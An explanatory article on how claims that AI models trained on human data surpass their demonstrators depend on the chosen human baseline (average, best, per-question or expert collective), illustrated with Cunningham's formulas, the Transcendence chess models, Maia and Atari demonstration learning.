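# Which human baseline a claim of surpassing the training demonstrators is measured against

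## The claim of a human-level ceiling and the baselines used to test it

A human baseline is the score that people get on a task that researchers also give to an AI system. Researchers compare the two scores to decide whether the system is above or below human level. Much of the argument about AI models trained on human behaviour, such as chess programs that learn from human games and language models that learn from text people have written, depends on the choice of baseline. The ceiling claim is that a model trained on human data cannot do better than humans, but in some published results such a model does seem to do better. Very often the two sides are comparing models with different humans. A model can play better chess than the average player it learned from but worse than the best of them, and whether it beats an expert can depend on whether the expert has ten minutes or an hour.

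### How a model learns from people

Imitation learning trains a model to predict what its demonstrators do. The demonstrators are people or, in some experiments, programs. Developers train a language model on a huge quantity of text that people wrote, repeatedly adjusting it to give a higher probability to the word the writer used next. This procedure never rewards the model for being right where the writer was wrong. If seven people in ten give a wrong answer to a question, the best possible predictor puts 70 per cent of its probability on wrong answers. A chess model trained on human games is likewise rewarded for predicting the players' blunders. Imitation therefore seems to limit a model to the level of its demonstrators, since a perfect copy of a player plays exactly as well as the player.

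In reinforcement learning, the model acts, something scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The score might come from winning a game, from a program that checks proofs, or from a person who rates the output. The method can therefore favour behaviour that no demonstrator showed the model.

Selection needs no further training. It involves drawing many outputs from the model and keeping the one that a test or score ranks highest. Suppose a model solves a certain problem on one attempt in twenty, and a checker can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, a hundred of them will include at least one correct solution about 99.4 per cent of the time. Game programs use a related method when they search ahead through many possible moves and pick the one that scores best.

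Few current systems rely on imitation alone. Jeremy Kahn explains in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Fortune, 2026) that large language models first learn to predict text and then go through a second phase, often with human evaluators giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. Nearly every language model can therefore be described as "trained on human data", and its success is weak evidence about what imitation can do by itself.

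### What Silver and Sutton claim

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) grant that imitating humans reproduces many human abilities "to a competent level". But they write that for many important subjects and jobs, this approach "in isolation has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence".

The words "in isolation" limit the claim to imitation alone. Silver and Sutton's claim allows a system that adds search or reinforcement learning to go far past every human, and they expect this to happen. They don't specify which humans a system must beat to count as superhuman, but some of their reasons suggest a very high bar. They argue that new theorems and scientific breakthroughs lie outside current human understanding, so no existing human data can contain them. This argument is about exceeding everyone, so showing that a model writes better than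 the average person whose text it learned from would not refute it.

Silver and Sutton support the claim of a human-level ceiling with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have reasoned about a physical problem in terms of spirits. One trained 300 years ago would have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics. People moved from each way of thinking to the next by making hypotheses and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think a machine that only copies human thought would keep reasoning as its sources did.

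Silver and Sutton describe another ceiling, which applies to reinforcement learning when the reward is a human expert's opinion of an action and nobody measures what the action led to. They argue that the agent then cannot discover strategies that the expert underrates, and they call this ceiling "impenetrable". Kahn illustrates it with move 37 in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee. The human commentators took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Raters might well have given it a thumbs down. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns from its own experience.

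Human raters probably set a higher ceiling than human writers, because people can often recognise a good summary or a persuasive argument that they could not have written. So a model trained on ratings can surpass the writers but is still limited by the raters' judgement.

Even AlphaProof, the most impressive of Silver and Sutton's examples, raises the question of which humans it surpassed. This Google DeepMind system started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more with the help of a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It went beyond the proofs it started with, but a medal is no evidence that it was better than the best living mathematicians, or even the best pupils in the contest.

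### Why imitation might go past its demonstrators

The main argument against a ceiling is that predicting what people write can require knowing more than they do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the astronomer Tycho Brahe as an example. In the late 1500s, Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night without finding the laws that govern them. In the page's thought experiment, an AI trained only on texts from before 1601 has to predict each position of Mars in Brahe's journal. Brahe wrote down the numbers, but the motion of the planets determined what they were. Training would strengthen whatever parts of the AI could work out when Mars would appear to reverse direction, and a good enough predictor would come to understand something about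 planetary motion that Brahe did not.

Text that humans write is partly a record of things that are not human. A more modern example is a chess game between two computer engines that somebody posts online. A model cannot predict the moves well unless it plays about as well as the engines, even though a human uploaded them.

This is an argument about what is possible in principle. The Brahe page treats whether today's architectures and data can achieve this as a separate question, and cites studies in which language models trained on orbital trajectories failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. Its main text dates from early 2025 and is out of date in one respect, because AI systems have since produced much new mathematics. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), lists among other results a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.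 But such systems rely heavily on reinforcement learning and large numbers of attempts, so their successes do not establish what imitation alone could do.

The Brahe story and the story of the agent stuck with spirits could both be right about the same model, though they seem to contradict each other. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) compares two prompts. One is a question about where Venus will be on 16 June. The other is the start of a report for the model to finish, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be". A good imitator should complete the first with what people believed and the second with what people saw. If the model has learned a pattern in the observations that nobody noticed, only its answer to the second prompt will show it. How much a model can gain from imitation therefore depends on how much of its data records observations and how much records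 opinions.

Better extrapolation from the same observations is one of five mechanisms that Cunningham derives. The simplest is noise reduction. Different people make different mistakes, and a model that gives the typical answer avoids many of them. Another is specialisation. People mostly write about what they know, so a model can answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about insects like an entomologist, although no single person is both. A further mechanism draws on tacit knowledge, as when people can tell that a picture is attractive but can't make one. A model that has learned their judgements can search for a picture that scores highly on them, which means adding selection or reinforcement learning to the imitation.

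The remaining mechanism, interpolation, lets a model answer a question that no human can. In Cunningham's version there are three hidden quantities, and each person observes only certain sums and differences. For example, the quantities might be 5, 2 and 1. Anna sees that all three add up to 8 and that the first minus the second plus the third is 4. She can work out that the second is 2 but cannot separate the first from the third. Ben also sees the total of 8, and that the first plus the second minus the third is 6. He can work out that the third is 1 but cannot separate the first from the second. If asked for the first minus both of the others, neither can be sure of the answer. A model trained on everything the two wrote down has enough information to recover all three quantities and give the answer, 2.

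This depends on Anna and Ben writing only about what they have observed. If they also wrote down guesses about everything else, Cunningham expects that a model would learn something like the average of their beliefs and would do worse than Anna on questions about what she had observed. He thinks language models work as well as they do because people tend to write within their expertise. He also found little clear evidence of superhuman performance at the time, partly because many tests use human answers as the key, so a model that was right where the key was wrong would lose marks.

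### Which people, which score, which conditions

The phrase "human level" leaves open which people to test, how to combine their scores, and what conditions they work under. Common baselines differ in these choices.

| Baseline | People | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | Those whose behaviour is in the training data | The mean of their scores | Often those in which they produced the data |
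| Best demonstrator | The same | The highest score that any one of them reaches over the whole test | The same |
| Best human on each question | Any stated group | A composite of the best human answer to each question, taken separately | Vary |
| Best living expert | Anyone alive, in the training data or not | The score of the strongest person | Often the expert's normal ones |
| Matched experts | Experts recruited for the comparison | The mean or the best attempt, depending on the study | The same time, tools and compute as the AI system |

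Compute here is the amount of calculation available, often counted in hours on a stated chip.

The choice of people behind a "human" score can matter more than any difference between models. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40 per cent, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90, a gap of about fifty points between two educated people. Cunningham gives the best model's score at the time as 84 per cent, which is now long out of date. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits their purpose of placing a system within the range of human abilities, but it does not test the ceiling claim, because it need not include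 anyone who contributed to the training data.

The ability of a large language model's average demonstrator is nearly impossible to measure. Researchers can look up the ratings of the players in a chess database, but they can't test everyone who has written on the web. They therefore tend to compare language models with some other group, and the result bears on the ceiling only to the extent that this group resembles the people who wrote the training text.

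Burnell and colleagues distinguish a system that scores above the human sample's median from one that reaches its 99th percentile. Beating the sample's maximum would be a stronger test still, but they note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also can rise but never fall as more people join the sample, so beating the best of four people is a modest achievement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited, and warns that small samples make baselines noisy.

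The number of attempts compared also affects the result. Cunningham describes an experiment in which GPT-4 and people recruited online had to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. GPT-4's answers scored perhaps one standard deviation above the average human answer, but the gap was smaller when the comparison used only each participant's best answer.

The conditions under which people are tested get the least attention. Burnell and colleagues want people to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools as the AI system, but current practice falls far short of this. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on tests of how well AI models understand images. Only 49 of the reports gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people. Readers of the other 48 can't tell whether people glanced at each picture or studied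 it for ten minutes.

Instructions can distort a comparison just as badly. In one study that Cunningham discusses, raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 70 per cent of the time. The raters had explicit criteria, but as far as Cunningham could tell, the human writers had no incentive to meet them. The model may have been better at summarising, or its summaries may have been preferred only because the human writers weren't aiming to meet those criteria.

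The remedy is to compare AI systems with experts who have the same resources, which is expensive. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in AI research, had at least two specialists attempt each task with the same compute, time and coding assistant as the AI systems. Matching has a drawback as a measure of human ability, since experts do not normally work under a machine's time limit. It shows who does better with equal resources, which is different from how good people can get.

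### Cunningham's four inequalities

Cunningham turns several of these baselines into formulas. Let *q* be a question and *a*(*q*) its correct answer, expressed as a number. Let *ā*(*q*) be the computer's answer and *â*ᵢ(*q*) the answer of human *i*, where there are *m* humans numbered from 1 to *m*. The symbol E means the average over all the questions, Σᵢ means the sum over all the humans, and minᵢ means the smallest value that any of them achieves. The error on a question is the squared distance from the correct answer, so the computer's overall error is

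E[(*a*(*q*) − *ā*(*q*))²].

The computer counts as superhuman, in one of four senses, if this is no larger than the matching quantity below.

| Sense | The computer's error must be no larger than | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | (1/*m*) Σᵢ E[(*a*(*q*) − *â*ᵢ(*q*))²] | The average of the humans' errors |
| Medium | E[(*a*(*q*) − (1/*m*) Σᵢ *â*ᵢ(*q*))²] | The error of the humans' averaged answer |
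| Strong | minᵢ E[(*a*(*q*) − *â*ᵢ(*q*))²] | The error of the one human who does best over the whole test |
| Super-strong | E[minᵢ (*a*(*q*) − *â*ᵢ(*q*))²] | The error left after taking the best human answer to each question |

If the *m* humans are the demonstrators, the weak sense corresponds to beating the average demonstrator and the strong sense to beating the best one, which is called transcendence in work on chess models. The super-strong sense uses the best human on each question as the baseline. The medium sense has no row in the earlier table because it compares the computer with a crowd that pools its answers before they are marked. None of the four formulas includes time, tools or compute, so those have to be specified separately.

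The weak bar is the easiest to clear. The squared error of an averaged answer is never larger than the average of the individual squared errors, and the best person never does worse than the average person. The medium and strong bars have no fixed order, because which one is higher depends on whether people's mistakes cancel out. If the correct answer to a question is 10 and two people answer 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4, but their average is exactly right, so the pooled answer beats the best person. If they answer 10 and 16 instead, their average is 13, with a squared error of 9, while the better of the two has an error of zero.

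Cunningham thinks imitation can easily clear the first three bars by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that clearing the super-strong bar requires interpolation, better extrapolation or tacit knowledge. That requirement seems right for large groups but too strict for small ones. If two people answer 8 and 12 and the correct answer is near 10, a model that only averages their answers beats both on that question. With a thousand people, the bar becomes very hard to clear, partly because somebody will usually land close to the correct answer by luck, and the composite baseline counts that lucky guess as human ability.

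### One model, five verdicts

An invented example shows how far apart the baselines can lie. Three demonstrators take a test of yes-or-no questions in three equally weighted areas.

| | Area 1 | Area 2 | Area 3 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator A | 90% | 50% | 50% | 63.3% |
| Demonstrator B | 50% | 90% | 50% | 63.3% |
| Demonstrator C | 50% | 50% | 80% | 60.0% |

The three demonstrators average 62.2 per cent, and A and B tie for the best individual mean, at 63.3. Taking the best demonstrator in each area gives 90, 90 and 80, an average of 86.7. An outside expert, whose work is not in the training data, scores 85 in an hour and 70 in ten minutes. A model trained on the three demonstrators' work scores 75 in ten minutes.

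| Comparison | Human score | Model at 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Average demonstrator | 62.2% | Above |
| Best demonstrator | 63.3% | Above |
| Best demonstrator in each area | 86.7% | Below |
| Outside expert, one hour | 85% | Below |
| Outside expert, ten minutes | 70% | Above |

The developers and a sceptic could truthfully give opposing accounts of the model by choosing different baselines. It beat each of its demonstrators individually, and an outside expert in a timed contest, but it knew less than the demonstrators combined and lost to an expert who had time to think.

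With the same numbers, imitation alone has a ceiling, but its height depends on who answered which questions and how the model combines the answers. If all three demonstrators answer every question and the model copies one of them at random each time, it scores 62.2 per cent, their average. If it always gives the majority answer instead, and the three make their mistakes independently, it scores 68.3 per cent, which is better than any of them. But if the two weaker people in each area always make the same mistakes, they outvote the stronger one whenever they are wrong, and the majority answer scores 50 per cent, which is worse than any of them. If each person answers only questions in their own best area, a model that only copies them scores 86.7 per cent.

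The 86.7 figure is a mild version of the composite baseline, since it picks the best person for each area rather than for each question. If the three people make mistakes independently, at least one of them answers correctly on 96.7 per cent of the questions. Much of the extra ten points is luck, because people who score 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions may be guessing. Getting those points in practice would require knowing beforehand whom to believe on each question.

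### The expert collective

All of the baselines so far come from people working separately. The hardest problems usually go to large groups, and some researchers use such groups as the baseline. Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence as one that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually everything. They measure a collective by the best result that a large, well-coordinated group recruited from the whole human population could achieve, whether through its best individual or through a team of the ideal size.

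Genewein and colleagues imagine a baseline of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology and learning available in 2010. The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. The artificial system has to beat this group reliably, and Genewein and colleagues would expect it to need perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

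The baseline fixes technology at 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and textbooks improve. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case match a superintelligence at any task by building one first and then asking it. Ordinary comparisons have a smaller version of the same problem. The best living expert is a much stronger competitor with a modern AI assistant than without one, so a study's baseline is undefined if it doesn't report whether the expert had one.

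This bar is far higher than the others. A model could beat the best living expert in every field, one expert at a time, and still fall short of what ten thousand of them could do together. But the expert collective is hypothetical, because hiring ten thousand specialists for a decade to obtain a score is impractical. The nearest available substitute is a problem that a research field has worked on for many years without solving, though it is a rough one because real fields are seldom well coordinated and few of their members spend much time on any one problem.

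## Chess models trained only on the games of weak players

The simplest form of the ceiling claim, that a model copying somebody's work can at most reach that person's level, is still common. It appears in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training language models with reinforcement learning. Chess is convenient for testing this claim because players have numerical ratings and a researcher can exclude all games by strong players from the training data.

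Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained three models on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. Two of the three reached higher ratings than any player whose games they had learned from. The paper also proves that a model cannot beat its best demonstrator if it reproduces its demonstrators faithfully. The experiment is compatible with this proof because Zhang and colleagues changed how the models choose their moves after training.

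### The definition and the proof

Suppose there are *k* demonstrators, and in position *x* demonstrator *i* plays move *y* with probability *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*). Every move in every position earns some reward, such as the chance of winning after it. Let *R*(*f*) be the average reward over the test positions of someone who plays according to *f*, and let *f̂* be the trained model. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as the case where

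*R*(*f̂*) > maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

The model has to score higher on average over the whole test than the demonstrator with the highest average. This is the same baseline as in Cunningham's strong sense.

For the proof they idealise the training. Data are unlimited, the model can fit any pattern, and each demonstrator is equally likely to supply the move in any given position. Under these conditions the model that best predicts the data is the exact average of the demonstrators:

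*f̂*(*y*|*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(*y*|*x*).

A player's expected reward is the sum of the rewards of the possible moves, each multiplied by its probability. Averaging the probabilities therefore averages the rewards:

*R*(*f̂*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ *R*(*f*ᵢ).

A model that samples from what it has learned, with no adjustment, in effect picks a demonstrator at random for every move, so it scores exactly as well as the average demonstrator. An average is never larger than the largest number in it, so the model cannot outscore the best demonstrator, which completes the proof of the paper's Proposition 1.

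### How a low temperature produces a vote

A model picks its move by drawing at random from its probabilities, and a setting called the temperature, written *τ*, changes those probabilities. Sampling software usually raises each one to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, lower temperatures favour the likeliest move, and close to 0 the model plays that move practically every time. Suppose two players each find the right move 45 per cent of the time, and the rest of the time one always makes one mistake and the other always makes a different one. Their average puts 45 per cent on the right move and 27.5 per cent on each mistake. A model that has learned this average plays the right move 45 per cent of the time at *τ* = 1, 57 per cent at *τ* = 0.5 and almost always at *τ* = 0.001. A low temperature in effect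 takes a vote among the players, so the model can almost always play the right move even though each player gets it wrong more often than not.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outperforms its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if it would also do so by always playing the likeliest move. Lowering the temperature acts like a majority vote over the demonstrators' moves, but the votes can all come from one player. In one of their cases, the only demonstrator plays perfectly apart from occasional random moves, and a model trained on this player's games and run at low temperature makes no mistakes.

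Voting does not correct a mistake that most of the players make. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that changing a language model's temperature never adds a possible output or changes the order of the outputs from most to least likely. If 60 per cent of players fall into a trap, a model that has learned to match them will fall into it nearly every time at a low temperature, which is worse than its demonstrators.

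*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), about combining the answers of several models, notes that a weighted vote can only return an answer that some voter proposed. If the voters are the same people who make up the human baseline, a vote therefore cannot beat the best human answer to each question, because the best move proposed is always at least as good as the winning move. Averaging numbers can produce an answer that nobody gave, but chess moves cannot be averaged.

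### The ChessFormer experiment

Zhang and colleagues took their games from Lichess, a free chess website whose public records for January to October 2023 hold about a billion games. They removed all games with players rated above the chosen cap and trained 50-million-parameter transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". The researchers did not give them a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

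Zhang and colleagues rated each model by having it play 100 games against Stockfish at each of three levels. Stockfish is a chess program that is far stronger than any human at full strength but can be set to play more weakly. Each model's name includes its cap.

| Model | Rating cap in training | Rating at temperature 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1000 | 1000 | About 1450 |
| ChessFormer 1300 | 1300 | About 1500 |
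| ChessFormer 1500 | 1500 | Not above the cap |

The first gap is large. Under the standard Elo formula, which converts a rating difference into an expected score, a 1450 player is expected to score about 93 per cent of the points against a 1000 player, and a 1500 player about 76 per cent against a 1300 player. The gains appeared only at low temperatures, as the proof predicts.

To find the source of the improvement, Zhang and colleagues then took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001 and, for every move, drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the low temperature raised the average chance of winning from 37.8 to just under 40 per cent. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. In most positions the chance of winning hardly changed, but in a few it rose by more than five percentage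 points.

A vote should produce this result if weak players mostly make reasonable moves and lose through occasional blunders. Zhang and Malach (2024), in *Transcendence*, a blog post about the same work, imagine a complete beginner playing in front of an auditorium of 1000-rated players who all shout a move. If the beginner always plays the loudest suggestion, the beginner blunders only when a large share of the audience suggests the same bad move.

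If the rating cap is taken as the rating of the best demonstrator, ChessFormer 1000 and ChessFormer 1300 surpassed both the average and the best of the players they learned from. ChessFormer 1500 ended near the level of the players it learned from, so it did not surpass the best of them, and it is unclear whether it surpassed the average.

None of the three models plays nearly as well as the best living players. Zhang and Malach put the average player at around 1500, so the two successful models learned from weak players and reached about average strength. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the strongest humans at around 3000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1500 would be expected to score about one point in 5,600 games against an opponent rated 3000.

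### Whether the rating cap is a fair stand-in

The human demonstrators did not play the same Stockfish levels as the models, so the claim that the models surpassed the best of them depends on comparing the models' estimated ratings with the cap on the demonstrators' ratings.

A rating is only an estimate of strength, and some of the many players rated below 1000 are improving quickly and already play better than their rating. The best demonstrator in the data is therefore probably somewhat stronger than the cap. This hardly weakens the result for ChessFormer 1000, because someone who really plays at 1450 beats weak opponents so often that their rating soon rises. A true strength of 1400 or 1450 is much more plausible among players capped at 1300.

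Zhang and colleagues rated the ChessFormers by their games against Stockfish. They had first rated Stockfish itself by having it play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, which are programs trained to imitate human players. Stockfish was rated 1552 ± 45 at level 1, 1842 ± 45 at level 3 and 2142 ± 59 at level 5. All three levels were stronger than the models. A 1450 player should expect to score roughly 36 points in 100 games against level 1, 9 against level 3 and 2 against level 5, so the rating of ChessFormer 1000 depends mostly on its hundred games against level 1.

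The speed of the games matters too. Lichess keeps separate ratings for different time controls, which limit how long each player has to think. An undated snapshot of the Lichess profile of Maia 1, the weakest of the three bots, shows ratings of 1432 in blitz, 1513 in rapid and 1582 in classical games, a spread of 150 points for the same program. Zhang and colleagues don't state which time control they used to calibrate Stockfish, or whether the training games were all played at one speed. The rating cap of 1000 may therefore correspond to different levels of skill in different training games.

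Ratings earned against bots may not mean the same as ratings earned against people. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) had one chess model play both on Lichess, and it reached 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. They suggest three possible reasons: people resign lost positions that the model might have failed to win through indecisive play, bots may punish its tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups play each other so rarely that their ratings may not be comparable. On the last point, *Skepticism About DeepMind’s “Grandmaster-Level” Chess Without Search* adds that Lichess's normal matchmaking never pairs people with bots, so people who want to play a bot have to seek one out.

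A discrepancy of 600 points would be larger than any difference in the ChessFormer results. But Ruoss and colleagues' model was rated lower against bots than against humans, and an error in that direction would mean that the ChessFormers' ratings are too low. The Maia bots also play many games against people, which should tie their ratings more closely to the human scale.

ChessFormer 1000's 450-point margin probably holds despite these issues. ChessFormer 1300's 200-point margin is less secure, because a different time control and an ordinary calibration error could together remove most of it.

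The Maia bots provide separate evidence for the effect, since people have been playing them for years. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues reported that each version played above the level of the people it had learned from. They likened playing the weakest version to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Zhang and Malach name this bot as the main inspiration for their work. It was trained on games by players rated 1100 to 1199, and even its lowest rating in the Lichess snapshot is more than 230 points above that range.

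The strongest Maia, by contrast, was rated below the players it learned from. Those players were rated in the 1900s, while Lichess listed the model's blitz rating as 1644 in one undated snapshot and 1686 in a later one. Comparing these blitz ratings with the training level is as loose as the other comparisons here, but the ChessFormers show the same pattern, in which imitation lifts a model above weak players but not above better ones.

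### Why the gain disappears

Zhang and colleagues explain the failure of ChessFormer 1500 in terms of the diversity of its data. They suggest that a 1000-rated player is something like a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player is not like a 2000-rated player with added noise. Removing the noise from the weaker players' moves would therefore improve play much more than doing the same for the stronger players.

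To test this, they sampled a million games from each dataset and took the positions that occurred more than a hundred times. For each position, they calculated the entropy of the players' moves, a measure of how spread out they are, and divided it by the highest value possible for that number of legal moves. As they had predicted, the average ratio fell as the cap rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

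The evidence is thin because it comes from only three datasets, and the positions that recur a hundred times are mainly from the opening, the early middlegame and the endgame, while decisive blunders often happen in positions that nobody has seen before. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how much error a vote can remove. Players' choices may vary because many of them are blundering or because several moves are equally good, and players may agree on a wrong move as well as a right one.

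Shared mistakes are common in chess. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, found that a model trained on players of one level predicts those players' moves, including their errors, better than other players' moves. When a player makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. The group had thought weaker players might just make random blunders more often, which would be impossible to predict. A vote removes random blunders but not predictable ones.

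All three ChessFormers finished at a rating of roughly 1500, which may be as well as a small network can play from a list of moves without being given the board position. Zhang and colleagues do not rule out this rival explanation. Training the same network on games by players rated up to 2000 would help to test it. If the network still finished near 1500, the network itself would be the more likely limit.

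A larger model that learned from stronger players got much further, with the help of search. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained Allie, a model seven times the size of a ChessFormer, on 91 million blitz games by Lichess players of all levels. They could set the rating it played at. The best version also searched through possible continuations, guided by its own estimates of who was winning, and searched longer where a person would think longer. It played about evenly with opponents rated 2500, who are in the top half per cent of Lichess players. Versions without search had learned from the same games but were much less evenly matched with these opponents.

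If a vote removes random errors, a demonstrator who makes very few should be hard to beat. Results from Ruoss and colleagues fit this prediction. They trained a model to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each move, so its demonstrator was a single strong, consistent program. In ratings that included games against bots, Stockfish scored 2713 and the model scored 2299.

Monroe and colleagues (2026) also call their network Chessformer, but it is unrelated to the three models above. One version, trained on human blitz games, correctly predicts 57.1 per cent of people's moves, the best result so far. Another, trained on games that a chess program played against itself, became part of Leela Chess Zero, which went on to beat Stockfish in tournaments. The same basic design can therefore imitate amateurs or help to play better chess than any human, depending on what it is trained on and whether it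 is combined with search.

### Denoising, specialists and combined knowledge

Zhang and colleagues write that removing noise is no evidence that a model can produce new solutions that "a human expert would be incapable of devising". They also lowered the temperature of several language models on a reading test about Wikipedia articles and got better answers, but they did not compare those answers with the abilities of the people who wrote the training text. The test therefore supports the idea that a low temperature removes noise, but it doesn't show that the models beat any human baseline.

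Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extended the theory to other ways a model can outperform its demonstrators. They call the effect in chess "skill denoising" and add two more, "skill selection" and "skill generalisation". To test them, they invented a world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts such as who wrote a film or where someone died. All the names were fictional, so the facts could not have appeared in a language model's earlier training data. Simulated experts, each knowing part of this world, wrote the training text.

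In the denoising test, each expert knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and held a false belief about each of the rest. With 100 such experts, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1 it stayed close to 20 per cent, as Proposition 1 requires. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 are spread over many wrong ones, so the right answer is the most common. At temperature 0, the model was about four times as accurate as its best demonstrator. It still scored below a composite baseline that takes the best expert's answer to each question. That baseline scores practically 100 per cent, because the chance that none of the 100 experts knows a given fact is about one in five billion.

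Selection works even when most people share the same misconception, provided that those who know better write more about the subject. This drops Proposition 1's assumption that every demonstrator is equally likely to answer every question. For example, a lawyer might be right 90 per cent of the time about law and 50 per cent about medicine, and a doctor the reverse, so that each averages 70 per cent across the two subjects. If both write equally about everything, a model that copies them at random also averages 70 per cent. If each instead writes 80 per cent of the text on their own subject, the model averages 82 per cent, with no change in temperature.

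For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues prove that beating both in this way requires

E[(*r*ₓ(*a*) − *r*ₓ(*b*)) (*g*(*a*|*x*) − *g*(*b*|*x*))] > 0,

where *r*ₓ is an expert's expected reward on question *x*, *g* is the probability that a text about *x* comes from that expert, and E is the average over the test questions. In words, the better expert on a question must also tend to be the one who writes about it.

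In the experiment, each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, concentrated in certain areas. With enough experts who mostly kept to what they knew, the model became almost perfect, far above the best demonstrator and about level with the best human on each question. Selection can't exceed that level, because every correct answer has to come from somebody who knew it.

Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation by asking questions that no single expert had the facts to answer. For example, a question might ask which award a film's screenwriter had received, when one expert knew who wrote the film and another knew about the award. The training text included 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, but each fell within a single expert's knowledge.

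The model learned the individual facts almost perfectly but correctly answered only 34 per cent of the two-step questions that crossed between experts. Guessing whatever most often appears with the second relation scores 20 per cent. Rephrasing the training paragraphs in several ways raised the model's score to 37 per cent. When the model could write down the intermediate step, here the name of the screenwriter, it scored over 60 per cent.

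Abreu and colleagues predict when a model should learn to combine facts instead of memorising each combination. Memorising takes one entry for every two-step fact. Combining takes one entry for every single fact, plus a fixed amount of storage for the rule that joins them. If training favours the simpler solution, the model should switch to the rule once two-step examples outnumber single facts by enough to offset the rule's storage. The experiment had 80,000 examples and 54,500 single facts, which seems to be past that point unless the rule takes a lot of storage. Yet the model mostly failed to combine facts without writing out the step. Training evidently favours simpler solutions less strongly than Abreu and colleagues assume.

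Even 34 per cent beats the best human on each question, because here that human could only guess. This is the only one of these results in which imitation beats that composite baseline. However, two experts who could talk to each other would have answered every question, so a group that pools its knowledge is still ahead. The answers also all follow from facts that some expert had written down. Abreu and colleagues leave out what they call skill discovery, in which a model would find something that its sources do not contain even in pieces.

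## Game and robot agents taught by demonstration

The chess models learned only from human moves. Many agents that play video games or control robots also start from demonstrations but then improve through reinforcement learning, so when such an agent beats its demonstrators, it does not show that imitation alone can do so. Papers on these agents are useful for comparing baselines because they often report the agent's score alongside those of the average and best demonstrations.

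A demonstration here is one attempt at the task, such as one complete game. If one person plays five games, that person is both the average and the best demonstrator, and their ability is measured by their average score, but the best demonstration is the single game with the highest score. An agent whose average score exceeds the score of the best demonstration therefore meets a stricter standard than transcendence in the chess work, which compares averages with averages.

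### One player's Atari games

Atari 2600 games were for years a standard test of reinforcement learning. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, had a person play 42 of them, between three and twelve times each. Their agent first learned from the recordings to imitate the player and to estimate how many points each action would lead to. It then played the games, with points as its reward, and kept learning from both the recordings and its own games.

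The agent's average score beat the player's worst score in 29 of the 42 games and, by the paper's count, the player's best in 14. (In the paper's table, the agent falls just short on Amidar, one of the 14, with 2,325 points against the player's best of 2,341.) In the other 13 games, the agent's average was below the player's worst score. Hester and colleagues do not give the player's average, so it is unclear whether the agent outperformed the player in the 15 games where it scored between the player's worst and best.

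Hester and colleagues also trained two other agents, which help show where the gains came from. One, which only imitated the recordings, scored below the player's best attempt in every game and below even the worst attempt in 35 of the 42. The theory behind the chess models predicts that a faithful imitator will match the average demonstrator, but it assumes unlimited data, and these recordings held at most about 75,000 actions per game. A small mistake can also put an imitator in a situation the player never encountered, where it has no example to copy.

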